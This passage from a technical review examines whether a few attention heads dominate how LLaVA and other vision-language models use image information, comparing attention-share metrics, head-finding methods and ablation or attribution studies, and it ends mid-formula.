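The same measurements show that a baseline lower than an even split is also reasonable. In the seven models other than Gemma-4, the text sink received 40% to 65% of the question's attention, averaged over the layers measured. If a head in LLaVA-1.5 put half its attention on a text sink and divided the rest evenly, its image attention share would be about 0.44, compared with 0.89 for an even split. A head at the cut-off of 0.24 is below both baselines, but much closer to 0.44.

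None of the ten models is a LLaVA model. Applying one model's figure to another is risky when the range runs from 2% to 81%, so each model needs to be checked separately. Raj and colleagues ranked heads in LLaVA-1.6-7B by average image attention without separating out sinks, so some of their dominant heads may have been idle.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Two researchers can agree on what share of each head's attention goes to the image and still disagree about whether a few heads dominate. In a hypothetical layer of 32 heads, 2 heads each have a share of 0.60 and the other 30 each have 0.02. The shares add up to 1.80, and the top two heads account for 1.20 of that, or two thirds, so by this measure they clearly dominate.

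Another measure is the effective number of heads. To calculate it, divide each head's share by the layer's total to get a proportion $p_h$, then take the exponential of the entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_h p_h \ln p_h\right)$$

The effective number of heads is 32 if all heads attend to the image equally and 1 if a single head accounts for all the attention to the image. In the example, the top two heads each account for 1/3 and the others for 1/90 each, so the entropy is 2.23 and the effective number is about 9. That is well below 32, but most people would not call nine of 32 heads "a few".

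The two measures differ because entropy gives considerable weight to the 30 small shares. A variant that squares the proportions, $1/\sum_h p_h^2$, gives more weight to the large ones and puts the effective number at 4.4. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1. The table compares this layer with the one in the earlier example, in which three heads have a share of 0.60 and 29 have 0.08:

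| Measure | 2 heads at 0.60, 30 at 0.02 | 3 heads at 0.60, 29 at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Heads above the 0.24 cut-off | 2 | 3 |
| Part of the total held by those heads | 67% | 44% |
| Effective number, from entropy | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Effective number, from squares | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The two layers have almost the same number of heads above the cut-off, but attention to the image is spread much more evenly across heads in the second layer by the other measures.

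#### Averaging over heads and layers

Averaging over heads hides the differences between them. The mean share in the first layer of the table is 0.06, and it would be the same if all 32 heads had a share of 0.06. The layer profiles in *LLaVA-Mini* are also averages over heads, so they are evidence about which layers have high image attention, but not about whether a few heads are responsible.

Averaging the heads with the same number across layers is no better, because head 24 of one layer has no special connection with head 24 of the next. If head 24's share is 0.60 in one layer and 0.02 in each of the other 31, the average is 0.04, which hides the one strongly visual head.

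Pooling all the heads in a model can have the opposite effect. Suppose every head in the first two layers has a share of 0.60 and every head in the other 30 layers has 0.02. Then 64 of the 1,024 heads, about 6%, account for two thirds of the model's image attention. A sorted curve would make it look as if a few heads dominate, although the heads within each layer are equal and the inequality is between layers. Kang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by leaving out the first two layers, but a pooled curve can still mix differences between heads with differences between the remaining layers. Reporting the effective number for each layer would separate the two.

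#### Averaging over words

Attention to the image also changes as the model writes. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic problem, and asked for both answers in one reply. Attention to the image was lower during the introductory words ("The fruit in the image is"), peaked when the model named the fruit, and dropped when it gave the number. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the peaks changed places.

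The peak is important to the answer. Cutting off the image just as LLaVA-OneVision-7B was naming the fruit lowered its accuracy from 65% to 15%. Cutting it off during the introductory words did not lower accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues averaged over all heads and layers, so their results can't identify dominant heads. They also compared early, middle and late layers in the two 7B models, and found the sharpest attention peaks in the late layers and sometimes in the middle ones. This is compatible with the low image attention that others found in late layers of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, because average attention can be low even when it rises steeply for the one word that depends on the image.

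Averaging over a whole answer can therefore rank the wrong heads highest. In a ten-word reply, a head that gives the image 0.60 of its attention at one word and 0.02 at each of the other nine averages about 0.08. A head that gives a steady 0.15 to an attention sink in the image averages almost twice as much. If the question is whom to hire as a cook, the words that matter most are the ones that name the person, and a head that attends to the image only at those words could look almost inactive.

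## What individual heads pick out in the image

A head's image attention share does not show which part of the image the head attends to. Several research groups have looked for heads with a recognisable function, and most report that only a few heads perform it. But the groups define the function differently, and their lists of heads often overlap little.

### Heads that outline an object

Kang and colleagues looked for localization heads, whose image attention forms a compact region around whatever a phrase describes. They measured each head's image attention share and discarded the heads below a cut-off, which was 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then used spatial entropy to measure how scattered each remaining head's attention was in each of 1,000 RefCOCO samples.

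To compute it, they arrange the head's 576 image attention weights in the 24-by-24 grid of patches and mark every patch whose weight is above the average. Marked patches that touch, even at a corner, form one region. If region *n* contains $|C_n|$ patches, the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_n P_n \log P_n, \qquad P_n = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

A head's spatial entropy is low when most of the patches it marks lie in one place. If a head marks 100 patches in regions of 90, 6 and 4, its spatial entropy is 0.39 (using natural logarithms). If the 100 patches fell into 20 separate regions of five, the entropy would be 3.0.

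A head that concentrates its attention in one part of the image may still be attending to the wrong part. If it puts nearly all its image attention on a single visual sink token, it marks one patch and gets a spatial entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. Kang and colleagues counted how often each head had one of the ten lowest spatial entropies across 1,000 samples, and they argue that heads with high counts must be following the text. The count alone can't establish this, because a head that always marked the same corner of the image would also get a high count.

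The comparison with hand-drawn outlines of the objects is better evidence. Among heads selected in at least 1% of samples, those selected more often also tended to match the outlines better, with rank correlations above 0.7 in every model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 (L14 H24) ranked first and head 13 of the same layer (L14 H13) ranked second.

Kang and colleagues then used the top three heads to draw boxes around objects, without further training. They smoothed the three attention maps, added them together, marked the patches above the average and drew a box around the largest region. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. On the RefCOCO validation set, 86.5% of the boxes from LLaVA-1.5-7B were correct. Shikra-7B and Ferret-7B, which were trained to give object locations, scored 87.0% and 87.5%. The best earlier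 method without such training reached 65.0%, and CogVLM, a much larger model trained on the task, reached 92.8%.

The choice of heads makes a large difference. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B with different selection rules:

| Rule for choosing three heads | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| Highest image attention share | 23.9% |
| Lowest spatial entropy | 31.3% |
| Both criteria, with new heads for each picture | 67.4% |
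| Both criteria, with the same heads for every picture | 87.2% |

The first row is the most relevant to the claim in *VIGNETTE*, which also relies on ranking heads by image attention. The heads with the most image attention were poor at outlining the object in question, so the dominant heads in LLaVA-1.6-7B may not be the ones that locate the object a question asks about.

Four heads work about as well as three, but five do worse. Kang and colleagues passed the boxes to a separate segmentation model, which traced the object inside each box, and scored how well the tracing overlapped with the true outline. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score was 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three, 74.1 with four and 65.4 with five, apparently because the fifth map added more noise than information.

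### Heads that follow the word being read

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SparseMM*, searched for visual heads by having models read text in pictures. This task makes it clear where a head should attend, because when the model is writing "invoice", the relevant patches are the ones that show that word.

Each head's visual score comes from a test on 1,000 synthetic pictures of text in which the position of every word is known. For each word the model writes, a head scores a hit if the token it attends to most is one of the image tokens that cover that word. A hit counts as 1 divided by the number of image tokens that cover the word, so hits on small words count for more. The visual score is the head's average over all the words.

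High scores were rare in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Wang and colleagues estimate from maps of the scores that less than 5% of heads are visual heads. This is partly because the test is strict. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the correct patch and 0.31 to the marker at the start of the text scores nothing, even though it may carry much information about the word.

The group then tested the ranking by using it to save memory. As a model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for every head, which takes a lot of memory when there are thousands of image tokens. SparseMM limits how many tokens each head keeps. Every head keeps the 32 most recent tokens, and SparseMM divides 10% of the remaining budget equally among the heads and 90% in proportion to their visual scores.

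On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the inputs to LLaVA models averaged about 1,700 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-7B with Vicuna, which scored about 52% with all tokens in memory:

| Method | Average of 256 tokens per head | Average of 64 tokens per head |
|---|---|---|
| Budget follows visual scores | 52.3% | 47.8% |
| Equal budgets (SnapKV, an earlier method) | 46.1% | 34.0% |
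| Budget follows random scores | 45.8% | 32.0% |

The visual scores therefore identify heads that make good use of extra memory. This evidence is useful because it comes from the same model as the *VIGNETTE* case study, and because the comparison with random scores shows that not just any uneven division of memory would work.

The test covers only part of the path from image to answer, because the memory limit applies only once the model starts writing. By then, the question's tokens have already attended to the whole image through every head. Low-scoring heads can also need some memory. In the version of LLaVA-1.6-7B built on the Mistral language model, dividing the memory budget without sharing 10% of it equally among the heads cut the OCRBench score from 51.9% to 14.5%, while the Vicuna version lost only 1.5 points.

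In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues disabled the top 5% of visual heads. Accuracy on two text-reading benchmarks fell much further than when they disabled as many random heads, and disabling the next 5% caused a smaller further drop. The method for choosing the heads also involves reading. When the group instead chose heads by asking models to name objects in photographs, they got a noticeably different set. They attribute this to noise, since objects cover more patches than words do, but recognising objects may instead depend partly on other heads.

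### Heads tied to concepts

A head can also specialise in what it writes into the residual stream, regardless of where it attends. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues rank heads by how well their outputs can be rebuilt from the vectors of words chosen for a concept, such as "blue" and "green" for colour. Each word in the model's vocabulary has a vector, which the model uses to compute that word's final score.

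It does this one word at a time. It finds the word whose vector best matches the outputs over all the samples, fits the outputs as closely as possible with the words chosen so far, and repeats the search on whatever remains, typically for 50 steps. Let $H$ hold the head's outputs, $D_C$ the vectors of the concept's words and $W$ the fitted weights. Leaving aside any centring of the data, the head's score is the fraction of variation that the words explain:

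$$s = 1 - \frac{\lVert H - W D_C \rVert^2}{\lVert H \rVert^2}$$

For LLaVA-1.6-7B, Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over the image tokens. The ranking therefore reflects the heads' output at the image positions, before any word of the question has attended to them, rather than how strongly text tokens attend to the image.

They tested the ranking by changing the selected heads' outputs while the model captioned photographs. Reversing the sign of 16 heads' outputs removed nearly all colour words from the captions, and reversing other groups of 16 did the same for sentiment and quantity words. A standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its normal value. In one example, "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of words for each concept by more than 60%. Sixteen heads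 are 1.6% of the model's 1,024 and 32 are 3.1%, both more than the 1% given in the paper's abstract. The smallest edit with a clear effect changed eight heads (0.8%) in Mistral-7B, a text-only model.

These edits show that the chosen heads can control the model's use of certain words. They are weaker evidence of what the heads normally do, because reversing a head's output gives the model a signal it would not normally receive, and the edit applies to text positions as well as image positions. But editing random groups of heads from the same layers had much less effect, so the choice of heads matters.

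*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses head outputs to classify images. Its method, Sparse Attention Vectors, needs about 20 labelled examples of each class. For each head, it averages the output vectors at the final token across each class's examples. It then assigns each example to the class whose average is most similar to the head's output for that example. The 20 most accurate heads classify new images by majority vote.

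In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this raised accuracy on satellite images from 66.5% to 86.7% and on bird species from 85.3% to 97.5%. Using more than 20 heads added little. The paper describes these 20 heads both as fewer than 5% and as less than 1% of all heads, but they are 2.6% of the model's 784 heads (28 layers of 28).

The set of 20 heads varies with the task, and the method does not measure where they attend. A head may be useful because it carries information that other heads collected from the image in earlier layers.

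### Heads that find evidence in long inputs

Earlier research on text-only models identified retrieval heads, which find the relevant passage in a long document and copy from it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, extended the idea to images in a paper from May 2026. They place one relevant item, either a sentence or a small picture, in a long mixture of unrelated text and images, and then ask a question about it. With $Q$ for the question's tokens and $G$ for the tokens of the relevant item, a head's score is

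$$S_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{t \in G} a^{(h)}_{qt}$$

They then replace the question with "N/A", compute the score again, and subtract this second score from the first. This removes attention that an item would receive regardless of the question, such as attention to a visual sink token.

To measure how concentrated the scores are, Li and colleagues set negative scores to zero and find the smallest fraction of heads that together hold half of the total. Across six Qwen and Gemma models, this fraction ranged from 4.4% to 10.2%. It would be 50% if every head had the same positive score, and 12% if the scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, with no distinct group of retrieval heads. The bell curve is the stricter comparison: 4.4% is well below 12%, but 10.2% is fairly close to it.

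The set of heads also depends on the input. Li and colleagues compared the top 5% of heads for inputs of about 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The two lengths shared 60% of the top heads for finding images and 71% of those for finding text. At equal lengths, the top heads for text and for images overlapped by 51% on average, and by as little as 18%. When the researchers turned the sentence into a picture of text, the overlap with the heads for ordinary text was 79%, even though the picture reached the language model as image tokens.

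In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with videos. They inserted the same six-digit number either as speech or as a banner on the screen. In eight models that accept both sound and video, 69% to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for the two versions. Head scores agreed less well between spoken digits and natural images. They conclude that which heads are involved depends more on what the model is looking for than on whether it arrives as sound, text or image.

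When Li and colleagues disabled the combined top retrieval heads from four tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B, its score on questions about long documents fell from 48.2% to 5.7%. Disabling randomly chosen heads lowered it to 32.2%, so part of the drop comes from losing that many heads. The list of retrieval heads changes with input length, but this matters less than one would expect from the overlap figures, because disabling the heads found with short inputs still reduced image retrieval to zero in inputs of 100,000 tokens or more. Neither study of retrieval heads includes a LLaVA model, and a LLaVA-1.5 input with a single picture is less than a tenth as long as the shortest inputs Li and colleagues used.

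### How far the lists overlap

Even within LLaVA, two methods for finding heads that attend to the right object can lead to different heads. In *FiVL*, Aflalo, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) took words that depend on the picture, such as "girl", and used a segmentation model to mark the matching part of each image. They then computed the rank correlation between each marked region and each head's attention from that word. In LLaVA, heads (10,6) and (14,11) had the strongest correlations. Neither is L14 H24 or L14 H13, whichever number in each pair is the layer.

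Both lists may be right. Kang and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the input, whereas Aflalo and colleagues measured it from the word that names the object. Rank correlation also depends only on the order of the patches, so a head that gives the image 0.01 of its attention can score highly if that small amount falls in the right place. Kang and colleagues would have discarded such a head at the first step. The *FiVL* regions are also less reliable, since annotators judged only 58% of those they checked to be relevant to the word.

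Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, made a cleaner comparison by applying three criteria to one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They define gaze heads as those whose image attention moves to whichever region the model is asked about or is describing. To find them, they showed the model strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is the average attention that the final token of the prompt gives to the panel in question:

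$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

Here $A_{kk}$ is the head's total attention to panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*. The top-ten lists of highest-scoring heads, localization heads and image heads (those whose image attention is unusually high for their layer) were nearly disjoint. Only 13 heads appeared in all three top-100 lists.

If each list were 100 heads chosen at random from the whole model, fewer than one head would appear on all three on average ($100^3 / 1152^2 \approx 0.75$). The actual overlap is 13 heads, but this may be because the listed heads are in the same layers rather than because they have the same function. The top gaze heads are concentrated in layers 20 to 28, which contain 288 heads. Three random lists of 100 heads from those layers would share about 12 on average ($100^3 / 288^2$). The overlap is therefore weak evidence for a common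 core of visual heads.

Lists of heads made by a single method can differ just as much when the content changes. Basile and colleagues selected 16 heads in LLaVA-1.6-7B for each of several image collections. The lists for two collections of digits shared 13 heads, and the lists for two collections of satellite images shared nine, but no head appeared on both a digit list and a satellite list. Reversing the heads selected for one of the satellite collections left accuracy on handwritten digits unchanged. Together, the four lists contain 42 different heads. A different small set of heads could therefore dominate for each kind of question.

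### Why "few" can mean three heads or a hundred

The studies arrived at their numbers in different ways:

| Kind of head | Model | Number | Share of all heads | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (Kang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 | 0.3% | Accuracy of boxes and outlines |
| Concept (Basile and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 16–32 | 1.6–3.1% | Sizes chosen for the edits |
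| Classifier (Mitra and colleagues) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20 | 2.6% | Accuracy stopped rising much |
| Visual (*SparseMM*) | LLaVA-1.6-7B | About 50 | Under 5% | Inspection of score maps |
| Retrieval (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 58 | 5% | Cut-off from earlier research |
| Gaze (Gandikota and Bau) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 8.7% | Success in steering the model |

The 5% for retrieval heads is a cut-off rather than a finding, since any model would have a top 5%. The number of localization heads is a finding about drawing boxes, where one accurate attention map is enough to locate an object and a second or third only sharpens the outline.

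Gandikota and Bau needed about 100 heads because they wanted to change what the model describes. If several heads carry information about the same panel, redirecting three of them leaves the others supplying the original content, so changing the description requires control over most of them. Reading the information requires only one good copy. Three heads can therefore be enough to locate an object even if steering a description takes about 100 and both kinds of head belong to the same mechanism.

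### Readable heads and necessary heads

For the same reason, accurate boxes from three heads do not show that LLaVA-1.5-7B relies on those heads. L14 H24 might be one of many heads that carry information from the object to the answer, or it might attend to tokens whose transformed values have little effect on later layers. The box test cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the attention weights.

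Kang and colleagues found that on RefCOCOg, a related dataset with longer descriptions, the three LLaVA-1.5-7B heads gave correct boxes 82.3% of the time. When the model wrote out the coordinates itself, it was correct 2.92% of the time. Some of that gap may come from difficulty formatting coordinates, but the attention maps still contained accurate locations that the written answers did not. Kang and colleagues suggest that in ordinary text generation the localization heads may provide "only indirect support".

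The voting method of Mitra and colleagues gives a similar result for head outputs. On a test of whether a description contains invented details, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered correctly 34.7% of the time, which is worse than chance, while a vote of 20 of its heads was correct 80.8% of the time. The vote had the advantage of labelled examples that defined the two classes. But fine-tuning the model on the same examples raised its own accuracy to 78.3%, which means that much of the original problem was in turning the available information into an answer.

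## Which heads the answer depends on

Three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are enough to locate an object, but only tests such as ablation can show whether the answer depends on them. This section starts with tests on whole layers because they show roughly where in the network to look.

### The layers where image information moves

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in windows of nine layers in four LLaVA models. They used six kinds of question, such as whether a door is wood or metal, with about 920 examples of each. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. The other three models behaved similarly.

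Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image in the first few layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six kinds of question and by less for the other two. The early drop came mainly from patches outside the objects in the question, and the later one mainly from patches showing those objects. In the middle layers, blocking the final position's attention to the question lowered the probability by up to 30%. Blocking its attention to the image made little difference. For these questions, most image information first reaches the words of the question and moves from there to the answer.

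Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found a larger role for the direct route. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 images, and blocked the final token from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 10 had almost no effect. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of normal, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%.

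They also replaced the same image tokens with an average token before the language model received them, and 87% of the correct answers became wrong. Since blocking the direct route reduced performance by only a third, much of the object's information must reach the final token through other tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) similarly concluded in *What's in the Image?* that the question's tokens store information about the image as a whole. Their main model, InternVL2-76B, is far larger than any of these LLaVA models.

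None of this shows how many heads the answer depends on. A window of nine layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B contains 360 heads, and the result would look the same whether three or all 360 of them mattered.

### Why disabling one head changes little

Kim and colleagues tested individual heads in ten models: four LLaVA models (versions 1.5 and 1.6, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters), four InternVL2.5 models and two Qwen2-VL models. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph in one word. They used photographs with one main object from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and kept 200 for which the model answered correctly. The question does not mention the object or offer options, so the answer has to come from the image.

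They disabled each head by mean ablation, using averages from 100 COCO images. They left the text tokens' keys and values unchanged, so the head could still carry information between words.

To measure the effect, they subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the logit of the correct word, then rescaled the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every head cut off from the image scores 0. If disabling a head lowers the score from 1 to 0.97, that head accounts for 3% of the difference the image makes.

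In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% in 80% of cases. This is strong evidence against a few dominant heads, unless the drops were small because other heads took over when the researchers disabled one.

Researchers studying text-only language models call this self-repair. A head in a later layer may write little to the residual stream when an earlier head has supplied the information, and much more when that information is missing. Suppose the score depends on two heads, A and B. Normally A contributes 0.9 and B contributes 0.1, but B contributes 0.9 if A is disabled. Disabling either head alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, so each appears to account for only 10% of the score, although disabling both lowers it to 0.

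Self-repair is one form of redundancy. Redundancy can also be passive, when two heads always carry the same information and either copy is enough. In both cases, adding up the effects of disabling heads one at a time underestimates their combined effect.

### Estimating every head's contribution at once

Kim and colleagues therefore used head attribution, which disables many heads at a time. For each image, they disabled a random 75% of the model's heads, recorded the score, and repeated this 10,000 times with different random selections. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each run disconnects 768 heads from the image and leaves 256 connected. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the score from the list of connected heads:

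$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b = b + \sum_{n} x_n \theta_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head *n* is connected and 0 if it is disabled, and $\hat{\pi}(x)$ is the predicted score. The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much connecting head *n* adds to the score, and *b* is a constant. A coefficient of 0.04 means that connecting the head adds 4% of the difference the image makes, averaged over many combinations of other heads.

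That averaging keeps self-repair from hiding a head's effect. In the example with heads A and B, B is disabled in about 75% of the runs. Connecting A raises the score by 0.9 in those runs and by 0.1 in the rest, so A's coefficient is about 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. B's is the same. The one-at-a-time test gave each head only 0.10.

Kim and colleagues fitted the linear model on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest, where it explained 82% of the variation in the score for LLaVA-1.5-7B ($R^2 = 0.82$) and 83% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, the model in the *VIGNETTE* case study. Across the ten models, $R^2$ ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. So when three quarters of the heads are disconnected, the contributions of the remaining heads are mostly additive. This doesn't establish that they are additive in normal use, when every head is connected and backup heads matter most.

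The method is slow. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on a single graphics processor, one image takes 0.81 hours, so 200 images take about 160 hours. Kim and colleagues tried disabling between 12.5% and 87.5% of the heads per run, and the rankings were better when they disabled more than half. This fits the idea that a head's importance becomes visible only when its backups are also disabled.

### When a group of heads is enough but not essential

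Head attribution ranks the heads by their coefficients, and two tests check the ranking. Faithfulness measures whether the top heads are enough to produce the answer. The researchers disable every head, then reconnect them in ranked order and count how many it takes to raise the score above 0.8. Completeness measures whether the top heads include all the important ones. The researchers start with the intact model, disable heads in the same order, and count how many it takes to bring the score below 0.2.

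If contributions simply added up, the two counts would be about the same. A group that supplied 0.8 of the score would leave 0.2 for all the other heads, because the score with only the group connected and the score with only the others connected would add up to 1:

$$\pi(x) + \pi(1 - x) = 1$$

Kim and colleagues found that completeness took significantly more heads than faithfulness, and the gap was wider in larger models. They report the counts only in charts. The gap means that when researchers disable a group that is sufficient by itself, the remaining heads still score well over 0.2, so the two groups' scores add up to more than 1. In the example, A and B each score 0.9 alone, for a total of 1.8. One head is enough for faithfulness, but completeness requires disabling both.

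The claim that a few heads carry the fusion could mean that those heads are mostly enough on their own, or that the model needs them. For naming objects, Kim and colleagues have evidence that a small group of heads can supply most of the information about an object, but that the model can still name the object fairly well without that group.

In both tests and all ten models, ranking heads by head attribution required fewer heads than ranking them by image attention, by the effect of disabling each head alone, or at random. Head attribution has an advantage because its coefficients are fitted to the same score that the tests use. Even so, the result shows that image attention is an inefficient way to find the heads that matter.

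### High image attention does not predict contribution

Kim and colleagues compared each head's coefficient with its image attention share and found no significant correlation in any of the ten models tested, including LLaVA-1.6-7B. In the LLaVA models, many early heads give the image a large share of their attention but contribute little to naming the object. The heads that contribute most are generally in the middle and later layers. This is the most direct evidence against assuming that the heads that attend most to the image control the answer.

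The correlation may look weaker than it is because Kim and colleagues averaged image attention over all the text tokens, about 20 in their prompt, when only a few of them matter. When they blocked the image information reaching each token in turn, the large effects were at the final token and at the pieces of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, three such tokens preserved 97.7% of the score that the most important heads produced. A head that attended strongly to the image from only those three tokens would have a low average share. Measuring attention only at those tokens would be a fairer test, though a ranking based on broad averages has the same weakness.

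Attention weights are more useful for finding the patches that matter. Kim and colleagues repeated the attribution method with image tokens instead of heads, then compared the results with an average of the important heads' attention maps that gave more weight to heads with larger coefficients. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a patch's attention weight and its contribution was 0.70, but many patches with high attention contributed little, and some background patches contributed a lot. An attention map can therefore be a reasonable guide to what a head uses, if other evidence already shows that the head is important.

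Kim and colleagues found that almost no image information passed through the words of the question, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. "Is the door wood or metal?" contains words for the object and the possible answers, to which the model can attach visual information, while "What is the main object in the image?" contains no such words. Kim and colleagues also measured the role of each text token with only the most important heads connected, so a route that depends on other heads would not appear in their results.

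### Similar objects use similar heads

Some of the important heads are the same from image to image. Kim and colleagues found one group of heads that LLaVA-1.5-7B uses for most photographs and another that it uses only for certain kinds of object. For the second group, they compared the coefficients for up to 15 photographs of each object. Photographs of the same object tended to have similar coefficients, even when the object's size and position differed. Related objects, such as different animals, also tended to cluster together.

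The pattern did not depend much on wording. For nine other ways of asking for the main object, each tested on 40 images, the coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.97 with those for the original question (identical patterns would score 1). The groupings also held across 300 photographs, sketches and clip-art pictures.

They then used the logit lens to convert the outputs of the top five heads into words. For a photograph of a dog, the output of head 5 of layer 20 (L20 H5) was closest to "dog" and related words. For a doughnut, it was closest to words about baking, such as "bread" and "cookies". This head apparently carries the identity of whatever object is in the picture. Other top heads were harder to interpret. L14 H26 was among the top five for the dog, but most of its words were fragments with no clear connection to the picture.

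These results leave open whether a similar group of heads handles questions about people. Naming the main object is one of the simplest visual tasks, since the model only has to recognise one thing. To answer a question about whom to hire, the model has to compare two people and choose between them, possibly using information that it never represents as a single word.

### Are the early heads vital or unimportant?

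Bi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about early layers. They divided each model's layers into three equal stages and masked the 20 highest-ranked heads in one stage at a time. The ranking combines image attention, concentration and a bonus for early layers. For comparison, they masked 20 random heads from each stage. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaVA-1.5-7B lost, with its normal accuracy in brackets. Q-Bench tests perception of low-level visual properties.

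| Heads masked | MMBench (75.4%) | POPE (85.3%) | Q-Bench (63.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20, early layers | 24.4 | 28.2 | 20.9 |
| Top 20, middle layers | 11.9 | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Top 20, late layers | 6.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Random 20, early layers | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Random 20, middle layers | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Random 20, late layers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Without the top 20 early heads, accuracy on POPE falls to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. The loss is about seven times as large as for random early heads. These 20 are 2% of the model's heads, so the results seem to strongly support the view that a few heads dominate.

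The model labels may be mixed up, because the normal accuracies given here for LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly match those that Bi and colleagues give for LLaVA-1.6-7B in another set of results, where they masked between 10 and 100 early heads. But masking the top 20 early heads lowered both models' accuracy by about 20 to 30 points, so the main finding does not depend on the labels. The other set of results is less reliable because it repeats several values in rows for different numbers of heads.

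#### What masking removes

Bi and colleagues do not define masking, and their supplement does not clarify it. They use "masking" and "removing" interchangeably, so they probably disabled each head completely. If so, their test also stopped the head from passing information between text tokens and between image tokens. Kim and colleagues changed only what text tokens received from the image. An early head could be essential for processing the question but contribute nothing to identifying an object.

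That can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues blocked only the connection from the question to the image in the early layers, the probability of the correct answer still fell by about 60%. The early connection therefore matters for at least some questions, unless the fall came from the unusual state that the block created.

#### What replaces the missing information

The replacement matters too. A head's image output has a part that is similar for every image and a part specific to the current one:

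$$o = \bar{o} + \Delta o$$

Kim and colleagues replaced the image's keys and values with averages, which roughly preserves the common part, $\bar{o}$, and removes the specific part, $\Delta o$. Masking a head completely, or setting its image attention to zero as Zhang and colleagues did, removes both.

Early heads spread their attention over nearly the whole image, so much of their output may be the same for all photographs. Later layers may depend on this common part even if it contains nothing that distinguishes a dog from a boat. In that case, early heads would look essential when their output is removed completely, but unimportant when it is replaced with an average. Both results would be correct, but only the second would measure how much the answer depends on information from these heads that is specific to the picture.

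#### Different layers and different tasks

The comparison with random heads also has a weakness. The bonus in the ranking is largest in the very first layers and then shrinks, so the top 20 early heads may cluster in two or three layers, while 20 random heads would be spread over ten or eleven. Removing seven heads from each of three consecutive layers could do more damage than removing two from each of ten, whatever the heads attend to. A better control would draw random heads from the same layers as the top 20.

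The tasks also differ. Bi and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmarks where the question names an object or lists options, much like the questions Zhang and colleagues used. Early layers can begin connecting the image with those words, but the prompt Kim and colleagues used has no such words.

The most likely explanation is that early heads supply general information that the model needs for any image, while heads in the middle and later layers supply more of what determines a particular answer. To test this, researchers could replace only the image information that reaches the 20 early heads identified by Bi and colleagues, first with zeros and then with averages, on the same benchmark. If only the zeros caused a large drop in performance, the early heads would matter mainly for general information.

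The two studies disagree less about the late layers. Bi and colleagues write that up to 100 late heads can be removed without much effect. According to the supplement, this holds when the heads are chosen at random, and the table shows a loss of 5 to 7 points from removing the top 20 alone. The late layers may therefore also contain a few heads that matter among many that do not.

### Restoring a head instead of disabling it

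Researchers can also test a head by putting information back, a method called activation patching. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B and an older model, BLIP. They used pairs of pictures that differ mainly in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. They gave the model each picture with the same question and two possible answers. Then they ran the model on the goat picture again, with one head's output replaced by its output from the puppy run, and measured how far the model moved towards "puppy".

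With $\ell^*$ for the logits in the ordinary goat run and $\ell'$ for those after the replacement, the effect is

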